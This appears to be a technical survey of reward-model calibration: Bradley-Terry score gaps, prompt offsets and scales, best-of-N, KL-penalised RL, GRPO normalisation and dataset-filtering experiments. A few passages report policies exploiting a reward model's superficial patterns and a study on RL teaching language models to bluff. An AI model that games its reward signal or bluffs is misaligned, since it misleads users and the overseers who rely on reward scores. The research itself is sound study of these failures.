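# Reward-model calibration and coverage: when a score gap means the same thing across prompts and distributions

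## How comparisons become scores, and how the scores are used

A reward model is a program, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because helpfulness and tact are hard to define with rules, but people can fairly easily recognise them when comparing two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the early form of the method. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 for the last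 stage.

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. The reference policy is the same model before the last stage of training.

Very little in the training procedure guarantees that a response scoring 3.1 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1.1 on another, or that a two-point gap represents the same difference in quality everywhere.

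### One comparison, step by step

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the example of two answers to a medical question. One is cautious and admits uncertainty, while the other is shorter and omits a critical caveat. A labeller picks the cautious one, and the record contains only that choice. It doesn't include a score for either answer or show how much the missing caveat weighed against the extra length. Developers accept this loss because people find comparing answers easier than scoring them. As Zhao puts it, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still know which of two is better.

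The reward model processes the prompt with each answer separately. In the usual design, a small linear layer on top of the language model converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, the score. Suppose early in training the cautious answer scores 1.2 and the short one scores 1.7. This order is wrong, and correcting it through training requires a measure of how wrong it is.

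That measure comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking items from paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, starts from its original form: each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

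where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the two scores, the score gap, enters the formula. A gap of 0 stands for a 50% chance that a labeller prefers the first response, a gap of 1 for 73%, a gap of 2 for 88% and a gap of 3 for 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so above zero equal steps in score buy less and less probability.

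The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

In the medical example, the gap is −0.5, the probability is 38% and the loss is 0.97. The gradient pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.62. If the cautious answer had already been 2 points ahead, the loss would have been 0.13 and the force 0.12. Zhao accurately describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

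A score gap estimates the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. If a hundred labellers judge the same pair and 88 choose the cautious answer, training on those 88 votes widens the gap, training on the other 12 narrows it, and the two effects balance at a gap of about 2. A typical training record holds only one verdict, so in practice the estimate depends on other pairs that the network happens to represent in similar ways.

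InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that scattering them through the training data made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept all pairs from one prompt in one batch. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so labellers never compare responses to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good proof.

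The Bradley-Terry model is a crude assumption about how people judge. Zhao treats it as a local approximation because real labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values.

### What people do with the scores

Best-of-N is the simplest use of the scores. It samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Lambert notes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on an answer. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest within the prompt, so adding five to every score or multiplying every score by ten does not change which response it selects.

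Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses, so it matters whether they are selected per prompt or across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt yields scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best five of all twenty drops the fifth prompt, whose best response scores only 0.6, and adds a second response to the third prompt, which scores 0.7.

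Adding 0.3 to all four scores under the fifth prompt leaves every gap within that prompt the same, so no comparison in the training data could contradict the change. The selection per prompt also stays the same, but the pooled selection now takes two responses to the fifth prompt, at 0.9 and 0.8, and loses both of the responses that scored 0.7. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) states the general result that adding a constant to all scores under one prompt (a prompt offset) leaves every best-of-N choice the same but can change what a filter keeps from a dataset that spans many prompts.

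A fixed quality threshold must also mean the same thing on every prompt and on data that arrives later. Some systems use one to query several language models in sequence, stopping at the first answer that a scoring model rates as acceptable, and some data pipelines discard everything below a threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one part of HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses with human helpfulness ratings. For five of six reward models, the same thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the other part, and 46 to 60% of the successor dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, but a user who wanted the top 30% would still have kept about half the data.

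Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability toward high scorers. A penalty charges the policy for leaving the reference policy. It is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over responses that the new policy writes, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets its price. The objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Zhao proves that the best policy under it is

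$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing this expression for one response by the same expression for another shows what a gap does:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response over the second by about 7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. A prompt offset cancels out and leaves these odds unchanged, but a prompt scale, which multiplies all the gaps under one prompt, changes them. Doubling the gaps has the same effect as halving $\beta$ for that prompt alone, so the policy moves further from the reference whether or not labellers were any surer of their choices. Real training only approximates this solution, since nobody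 can enumerate all possible responses, but the resulting policy still depends on gap size.

Model routing, a newer use, needs score gaps to be comparable across prompts, but not the scores themselves. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, predict the average score that each of several language models would earn on a prompt before any of them answers. Their router picks the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for computing cost. All the candidates face the same prompt, so an offset cancels here too. The penalty does not scale with the scores, however, so the router will overspend on prompts where the reward model happens to produce larger gaps.

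| Use | What the decision compares | What it needs from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Responses to one prompt | The right order within the prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Responses to one prompt, against a penalty with one price everywhere | Gap sizes on one scale for all prompts |
| Routing with a cost charge | Models on one prompt, against their cost | Gap sizes on one scale for all prompts |
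| Filtering a pooled dataset | Responses to different prompts | Levels comparable between prompts |
| Fixed threshold | Each response against a constant | Levels comparable between prompts and between datasets |

### Reward models beside checkers and judges

Learned reward models are now used alongside two other sources of reward. One is the automatic checker, which runs the code or compares the final answer with a known solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an overview of fast decision models, cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as proof that such rules can be remarkably effective on their own, but limits them to criteria with an unambiguous ground truth. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1's training still ended with a stage that combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. The other source is a language model acting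 as a judge, also called a generative reward model.

Technical reports from 2026 describe systems that use rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models together. *GLM-5* (2026) lists the trade-offs. Rules are precise but narrow. Scalar reward models give a low-variance signal and train efficiently, but the policy can more easily exploit their superficial patterns. Generative reward models are harder to exploit in this way but noisier. The report calls scalar models "outcome reward models", a term that Lambert keeps for models that predict whether an answer is correct. Models of Lambert's kind learn from a separate right-or-wrong label on each response, so their zero point has a meaning that a comparison-trained model's zero point lacks.

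*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code. For open-ended tasks, it uses a generative model that compares each response with a fixed reference response, then converts the model's confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate and uses that as the reward. This puts rewards for every prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, but a 70% win rate earns the same reward whether the reference is weak or strong. *AgentOmnia* (2026), on training models for agent tasks, reduces both rule checks and rubric scores to 0 or 1 and uses a language-model judge when a rule fails to execute. Binary rewards have no gap sizes to misread, but they depend on where the line between 0 and 1 is drawn.

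The scalar reward model trained on comparisons is one component among several, and is best suited to judging quality that no rule can check. Lambert says that generative judges tend to score below existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that the existing models remain important.

### Four questions in one

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model predicts which response a labeller will prefer, so if it is calibrated, labellers prefer the higher-scored response in 73% of pairs with a score gap of 1. The term is more familiar as a description of language models' stated confidence, which is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are true. These two properties are largely unrelated. If labellers reliably prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, a well-calibrated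 reward model scores the false answer higher, by the margin their choices imply.

The question of whether a score gap means the same thing across prompts and distributions has four parts, and a reward model can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Does a given gap predict the same preference rate on every prompt? This is gap calibration. An average over a whole test set can conceal a failure, because gaps that run too large on poems and too small on code may balance out. Best-of-N survives such a failure, and reinforcement learning does not.

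2. Are score levels comparable between prompts? Comparisons within prompts cannot settle this. Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that in theory only differences between responses to the same prompt are sure to mean anything. Levels may turn out to be comparable anyway, as a side effect of how a pretrained network generalises, but that has to come from evidence about the particular model.

3. Does a larger gap mean a larger difference in quality? The Bradley-Terry gap tracks how predictably people choose, which is a different thing. Nearly everyone prefers the version of a letter without the typo, so a trivial improvement can earn a large gap, while two essays that differ enormously may split the labellers and earn a gap near zero. Labellers sometimes record how strongly they prefer a response, but most developers keep only the direction. Meta's Llama 2 used the strength as an extra margin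 in the loss, and by Lambert's account the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

4. Do the answers survive on text unlike the training data? This depends on coverage, meaning how well the collected comparisons determine the scores of the responses that a policy actually produces. Coverage is relative to a policy. Comparisons between an old model's responses may pin down the scores of that model's typical output and say little about on-policy responses, those drawn from the policy as it currently is. Zhao gives this as one reason for the KL penalty, which holds the policy near the region where the reward model has training data. Reinforcement learning nonetheless moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, including responses that no labeller has compared with anything.

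## What comparisons determine and what they leave free

Even unlimited comparisons on every prompt would leave part of each score undetermined. To see why, take a reward model $r$ and build a second one, $r'$, by adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score under prompt $x$. For any two responses to that prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

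The Bradley-Terry loss, the best-of-N choice and pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher) depend only on these differences, so all three are the same for both models. Zhao concludes that the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt.

A filter that pools responses from several prompts does depend on $c(x)$. Suppose two answers to a tax question score 2.0 and 1.0, and two limericks for another prompt score 1.5 and 0.5. The filter keeps the top two of the four.

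| Offset on the limerick prompt | Tax answers | Limericks | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 0.5 | The better tax answer and the better limerick |
| +2 | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.5, 2.5 | Both limericks |
| −1 | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.5, −0.5 | Both tax answers |

The gap within each prompt is 1 in every row, so the three reward models fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose human raters would give the tax answers 4 and 3 on a common scale and the limericks 2 and 1. The kept sets then average 3, 1.5 and 3.5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a formula for such changes. The change in the average equals the fraction of the kept set that the filter replaces, multiplied by how much better the added responses are, on average, than the ones they replace. Moving from the first row to the second replaces half the set, swapping a 4 for a 1, which lowers the average by 1.5. An offset only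 changes how many responses the filter keeps from each prompt, and cannot make it keep a prompt's weaker response while dropping the stronger one.

### Where the unit of score comes from

Comparisons determine the size of the score gap between two responses. If one response gets 88 of 100 votes, the gap settles at about 2. The logistic function has a fixed scale, so each extra point multiplies the odds that a labeller chooses the higher-scored response by the same factor. But the gap reflects labellers' choices, so if they choose less consistently on one kind of prompt, the gaps there shrink, even if the responses differ just as much in quality.

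Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, puts this into a formula. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality that a labeller would find after weighing everything relevant, and let $a$ be a multiplier for how much of that difference comes through with the time and attention available. Leaving aside fixed habits such as favouring the first response shown,

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = a\,\Delta$$

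A well-fitted reward model reproduces the left-hand side, so its gap is $a\Delta$. For a quality difference of 2, labellers pick the better response 88% of the time when $a=1$, and the gap is 2. When $a=0.5$, they pick it 73% of the time and the gap is 1. If $a$ is the same everywhere, it only changes the unit of the whole scale, but if it varies by prompt, it becomes a prompt scale.

The votes identify only the product of the quality difference and how clearly labellers see it. A difference of 1 that they see clearly and a difference of 2 that they see half as clearly both produce a 73% vote for the better response, and collecting more votes only measures that 73% more precisely. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because they are close in quality from pairs that are hard to judge because the difference is hidden. Two proofs may split the labellers evenly because they are equally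 good, or because one contains an error that few people would find in the time allowed. A Bradley-Terry model gives a gap near zero in either case.

Xing's formula is a simplification, motivated by an economic theory of costly attention but not strictly derived from it. An existing perceptual dataset provides some evidence that the multiplier varies. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so Xing could compare choices with true differences. Each extra step of difference raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. At one step, that means being right about 61% and 94% of the time, respectively. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, so the sixfold range may not carry over. But if labellers differ even half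 as much and work on different kinds of prompts, their differences will appear in the reward model as differences in prompt scale.

Low attention also increases the number of votes needed to learn which of two responses is better. If labellers pick the better response 52.5% of the time, Xing's lower bound shows that identifying it with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 votes. Halving $a$ quadruples that number.

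The multiplier can also vary between pairs under one prompt, and then there may be no set of scores that reproduces the choices. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer the best to the middle one 60% of the time, the best to the worst 60% and the middle one to the worst 88%. In log odds these rates are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Score gaps have to add up, so gaps of 0.4 and 2 would put the best response 2.4 ahead of the worst, but the direct comparison puts it only 0.4 ahead. The Bradley-Terry fit spreads this discrepancy across the three pairs and ranks the middle response first, so best-of-N would choose the wrong response even though most labellers preferred the better response in every pair.

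Inconsistencies of this kind appear in real votes, though they look small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. In these votes, 4.2% of the variation in log odds could not be reproduced by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant, but the best fit with one score per model lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The votes also pool many users and prompts, which can create such inconsistencies even when every user is attentive.

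Separating $a$ from $\Delta$ takes information beyond the verdict, and response time may provide it. In the bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give larger gaps to comparisons that labellers settled faster. It ranks comparisons by speed only within similar groups, such as one labeller's work, because some people are quicker than others. In tests with simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Kaufmann and colleagues note that without a signal of this kind, standard training can learn how strong a preference is only by generalising between comparisons.

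### Comparisons that never connect

The comparisons form a graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges join pairs that a labeller has compared. Xing proves that if a path links every pair of responses and the choice rates are consistent, the scores are unique up to one additive constant shared by all responses. If the graph splits into separate groups, each group has its own constant, and the comparisons cannot determine the level of one group relative to another.

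Standard preference data always split into disconnected groups like this, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. A dataset with 30,000 prompts has at least 30,000 groups, each with its own free constant. The responses to a single prompt can also split into groups. Suppose labellers compare only response A with B and response C with D. Their votes determine the score gap within each pair but not whether A is better than C, so they don't settle which of the four responses is best. Ranking all the responses to a prompt together, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, avoids this split. But each response the policy writes later still starts out unconnected, because labellers haven't compared it with anything.

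A reward model still gives every response a definite score, because it computes scores from features that responses have in common. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The gap between two responses is then

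$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\theta\cdot\big[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big]$$

Comparisons can determine the weight of a feature that one response has and another lacks, such as citing a source. The same weight applies on every prompt, which partly links the score levels of prompts that no labeller has compared. A feature of the prompt alone, such as being about medicine, has the same value for both responses, so it drops out of the score difference and can have any weight without affecting the loss. That weight is an offset shared by all medical prompts. To make the weights identifiable, Zhu and colleagues require them to sum to zero, a convention that carries no information about quality. Their error bound still covers only directions in which the compared responses differ.

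A deep network mixes the two kinds of feature, and the resulting offsets depend on details such as the pretrained weights and the regularisation. The offsets need not be random, since Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict average scores from a numerical summary of the prompt's text alone. But labellers never judged how high a prompt's scores should be overall.

Comparing responses to different prompts would connect the groups, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to such comparisons. But a few comparisons give only a rough estimate of the difference in level between two groups. If ten votes on a single bridging pair split evenly, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If all ten go the same way, the loss keeps falling as the groups move further apart, so the fit has no finite solution without regularisation.

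### What carries over to the trained policy

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is immune to offsets but not to scale. For offsets, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a proof that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. The method that the paper introduces, DPO, puts this freedom to use. The optimal policy is the reference policy times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a sum $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities under the prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

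$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\pi(y \mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)+\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But $\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every Bradley-Terry comparison of two responses to the same prompt, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

A prompt-specific scale factor does not cancel. Multiplying the scores under prompt $x$ by $a(x)$ has the same effect as changing the penalty for departing from the reference policy on that prompt from $\beta$ to $\beta/a(x)$, so the effective penalty varies across prompts.

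If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy produces the better one 88% of the time when the score gap is 1 and 98% when it is 2. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.33 for a gap of 1 and 0.60 for a gap of 2. Its maximum is 0.69, for a policy that always produces the same response.

The same difference in quality could produce both gaps if labellers picked the better response 73% of the time on one prompt and 88% on the other. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy would choose between the two responses as often as the labellers did. With $\beta=0.5$, it would square the labellers' odds, turning 73% into 88% and 88% into 98%.

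Whether the policy should move less where labellers are less consistent depends on why they are inconsistent. If the responses are close in quality, a small move is right, because little is at stake and the reference policy is a reasonable default. If the difference is large but hard for labellers to see, training is weakest where they most need help, such as in spotting a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing considers the second case the dangerous one for alignment.

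How much a bad scale matters also depends on $\beta$. Zhao explains that the policy stays at the reference when $\beta$ is very large and concentrates on the highest-scoring response when $\beta$ is very small. Gap sizes hardly matter at either extreme, but they do matter in practical training, which uses values in between.

### Normalising within a group or over a batch

Many training methods rescale the scores before using them to update the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples $n$ responses to one prompt and replaces each score with an advantage, a measure of how far the response stands above or below the rest of its group:

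$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Replacing every $r_i$ with $a\,r_i+c$, for a positive $a$, multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by $a$, and $c$ cancels in both. The advantages are unchanged, so GRPO removes the prompt offset and the prompt scale.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes real differences in gap size. In a group of two, the advantages are always −1 and +1, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the gap remains. A gap of 0.02, which predicts that labellers would choose the better response 50.5% of the time, pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 2, which predicts 88%. The same happens in larger groups. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Dividing by a standard deviation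 $s$ acts roughly like giving the group its own KL penalty of $\beta s$, so the group with nearly equal scores trains with a hundredth of the other group's penalty.

As a group's scores get closer together, the amplification of the gaps between them grows without limit, so a meaningless fluctuation in the reward model can produce a full-sized update. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantage itself as exploding, but no advantage in a group of $n$ can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.6 for a group of eight.

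Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for failures in training image generators. Their reward models gave similar images almost identical scores, and during training the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They replaced each score with the image's win rate against the rest of its group, as judged by a pairwise comparison model, and results on their own benchmark improved by 5.84%. This method also changes the reward model, so the gain can't be attributed to the wider spread of rewards alone. And if the pairwise model has to pick a winner between near-equal images, win rates can still range from 0 to 1, so they don't show how large the differences are.

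The problem can arise without a learned reward model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when reinforcement learning teaches a language model to bluff, describes groups in which every attempt at an answer is valid and earns only slightly more than not attempting. Dividing by the small spread in rewards turns that slight advantage into a large push toward attempting.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the spread depends only on the success rate $p$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that in large groups, dividing by the spread gives an improvement at success rate $p$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but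 skips the division, as explained in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. This still cancels offsets but preserves gap sizes, whether the gaps reflect quality or noisy labels.

Hu and colleagues keep the division but compute the standard deviation across a batch of prompts, typically with a thousand or more responses in total. One version of their method first subtracts each group's mean. Another samples only one response per prompt, so it can only subtract the batch mean. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, gives a similar batch formula for several responses per prompt. A batch of two prompts shows how the rules differ. The responses to prompt A score 1.00 and 1.02, and those to prompt B score 3 and 5.

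| Rule | A, lower | A, higher | B, lower | B, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean and group standard deviation (GRPO) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1 | +1 |
| Group mean, then batch standard deviation | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| Batch mean and batch standard deviation | −0.91 | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 |

In the last row, the offset affects training, so both responses to prompt A are pushed down and the worse response to prompt B is pushed up. On average over many samples this does no harm, because raising every response to a prompt equally cannot change their relative probabilities. In any one batch, however, the policy has sampled only a few responses, and the offset moves it toward or away from them regardless of their quality. Subtracting the group mean first avoids this.

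None of these rules settles how to handle scale. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is right if the gaps are small because labellers missed the difference, but wrong if the responses are equally good. We can't tell which from the votes, so choosing a rule means guessing whether the labellers missed a difference.

Experiments disagree about how much the choice of normalisation matters. *Magistral* (2025) compared group normalisation, minibatch normalisation and no normalisation in training a reasoning model, and found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of response length. Hu and colleagues cite a larger study, ScaleRL, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch normalisation slightly better. Both results come from training on reasoning, where most rewards are right-or-wrong verdicts. In a group of eight such verdicts, scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation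 is 0 if all agree, which leaves nothing to learn, and otherwise between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore favour one group over another by a factor of at most about 1.5. With scores from a learned reward model, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to 0 without being 0, so the small differences found with verdicts are weak evidence about such scores.

Hu and colleagues ran one test with a Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on 20,000 prompts with GRPO, using four responses per prompt, and with their single-response method, which uses batch normalisation. The final scores on a chat benchmark were practically equal, at 46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for their method, but GRPO's KL divergence from the reference policy grew much faster. They take this as a sign that GRPO was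 exploiting the reward model. One would also expect GRPO to move further for the same result if it uses part of its updates on trivial gaps. But the two methods also differ in the number of responses per prompt and in how they apply the KL penalty, and either difference could explain some of the extra movement.

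## Comparing scores between prompts

A reward model's average score for a prompt is meaningful in practice, even though training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt doesn't determine that average. Filters that pool responses from many prompts select better sets with raw scores than with scores that have each prompt's average subtracted. But these averages also vary with things that have little to do with quality, such as the format a prompt asks for or the gender of the person it mentions.

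A prompt's level is the average score of its responses. It reflects both how good those responses are and an arbitrary offset the network learned, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two.

### Predicting the level from the prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues predicted levels from the text of 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Each of five open language models answered every prompt 32 times, and the average score of those 32 answers was the prompt's level for that model. They used an off-the-shelf embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to turn each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. They then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the levels of half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

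With OpenAssistant-RM, one of three reward models in the study, the prediction accounted for 46 to 59% of the variation in levels (R² of 0.46 to 0.59), depending on which language model wrote the answers. Some of this predictability came from differences between the four categories, but much of it remained within each category. R² was 0.39 to 0.49 within chat, 0.26 to 0.50 within coding, 0.23 to 0.27 within instruction following and 0.19 to 0.34 within mathematics. The levels of a second reward model, GRM-2B-RM, were hard to predict within mathematics for four of the five language models. Its overall R² stayed high because its scores for mathematics prompts fell within a narrow part of the model's full range.

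Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. First, preference datasets typically have many prompts and few responses to each, so a pretrained network may generalise best by using one scale for all prompts. Second, some responses, such as refusals, may lose their comparisons on nearly every prompt, which would give the prompts a common low point.

Predictability is weak evidence that levels track quality, though. If a reward model added two points to every response to a cooking prompt, its levels would be very predictable, but the extra points would still be an error. Testing whether levels track quality requires a measure of quality from outside the reward model.

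### What a filter loses without the levels

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol is such a test. It takes a pool of scored responses to many prompts, a separate quality label for each response, and the number of responses to keep. It keeps the highest-scoring responses and reports their average label. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

The main pool came from HelpSteer and had 378 prompts with four responses each. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% of the pool leaves 454 responses, whose average rating is 2.83 if they are chosen at random and 3.73 if the highest-rated ones are chosen. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected sets that averaged 3.20 to 3.33, roughly half of the possible improvement over random selection.

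Almost all of the remaining shortfall came from the levels. A filter that kept a reward model's ranking within every prompt, but used perfect knowledge of the ratings to choose how many responses to take from each, could gain 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would add only another 0.035 to 0.055. Both gains overstate what a better reward model could achieve, because a single annotator's ratings contain noise that no model could predict, but the first is much larger than the second.

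Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the levels by having two small language models write six reference responses each to every prompt and subtracting the average score of these twelve from each candidate's score. This centring doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, but all six reward models selected worse sets with the centred scores.

| Reward model | Training data | Share of the set replaced | Mean rating of responses added | Mean rating of responses removed | Change in the set's mean rating |
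|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The three models trained on comparisons lost at least as much as the three trained on ratings, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine their score levels. The levels came from their pretrained networks instead, and were informative. Centring moved the selection away from prompts with good answers, so that between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 kept responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates.

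The loss is only an approximate measure of the value of the levels, because the reference average also depends on the quality of the reference responses. If the small models write bad answers to a hard prompt, subtracting their low average raises the scores of all candidates for that prompt, including bad ones, relative to those for other prompts. Six references from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, caused a smaller loss than six from either of the others. When the researchers used half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the reference average to subtract, the best fraction was zero in every case but one.

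Centring also hurt outside HelpSteer. On news summaries, labelled by how much of the key content they covered, five of six models selected worse sets and the sixth showed no clear change. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, the share of kept responses that followed every instruction fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On HelpSteer itself, two language models used as judges also lost points, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.10 and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 0.22. WildReward, a reward model trained to make scores comparable between queries, lost 0.17.

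### Training on the prompt averages

Human ratings can fix a reward model's levels if the training loss uses them. Let $r_j$ be the scores of $n$ responses to one prompt, $h_j$ their ratings and $e_j = r_j - h_j$ the errors. The ordinary squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 \;+\; (\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

An offset changes every error equally, so it doesn't affect the first part. Only the second part, which compares the average score with the average rating, penalises a wrong level.

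Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the full loss, another kept the second part of the loss but shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, and the third dropped that part. The shuffled version controls for the possibility that an extra loss term can help for reasons unrelated to its content. They repeated this for five random seeds and two model sizes, and tested on 1,123 other prompts. A random selection from these would average 2.85, and the best possible selection would average 3.81.

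| Average ratings in training | Kept set, 0.6 billion parameters | Pairs ranked correctly | Kept set, 1.7 billion parameters | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% | 3.23 | 76.1% |
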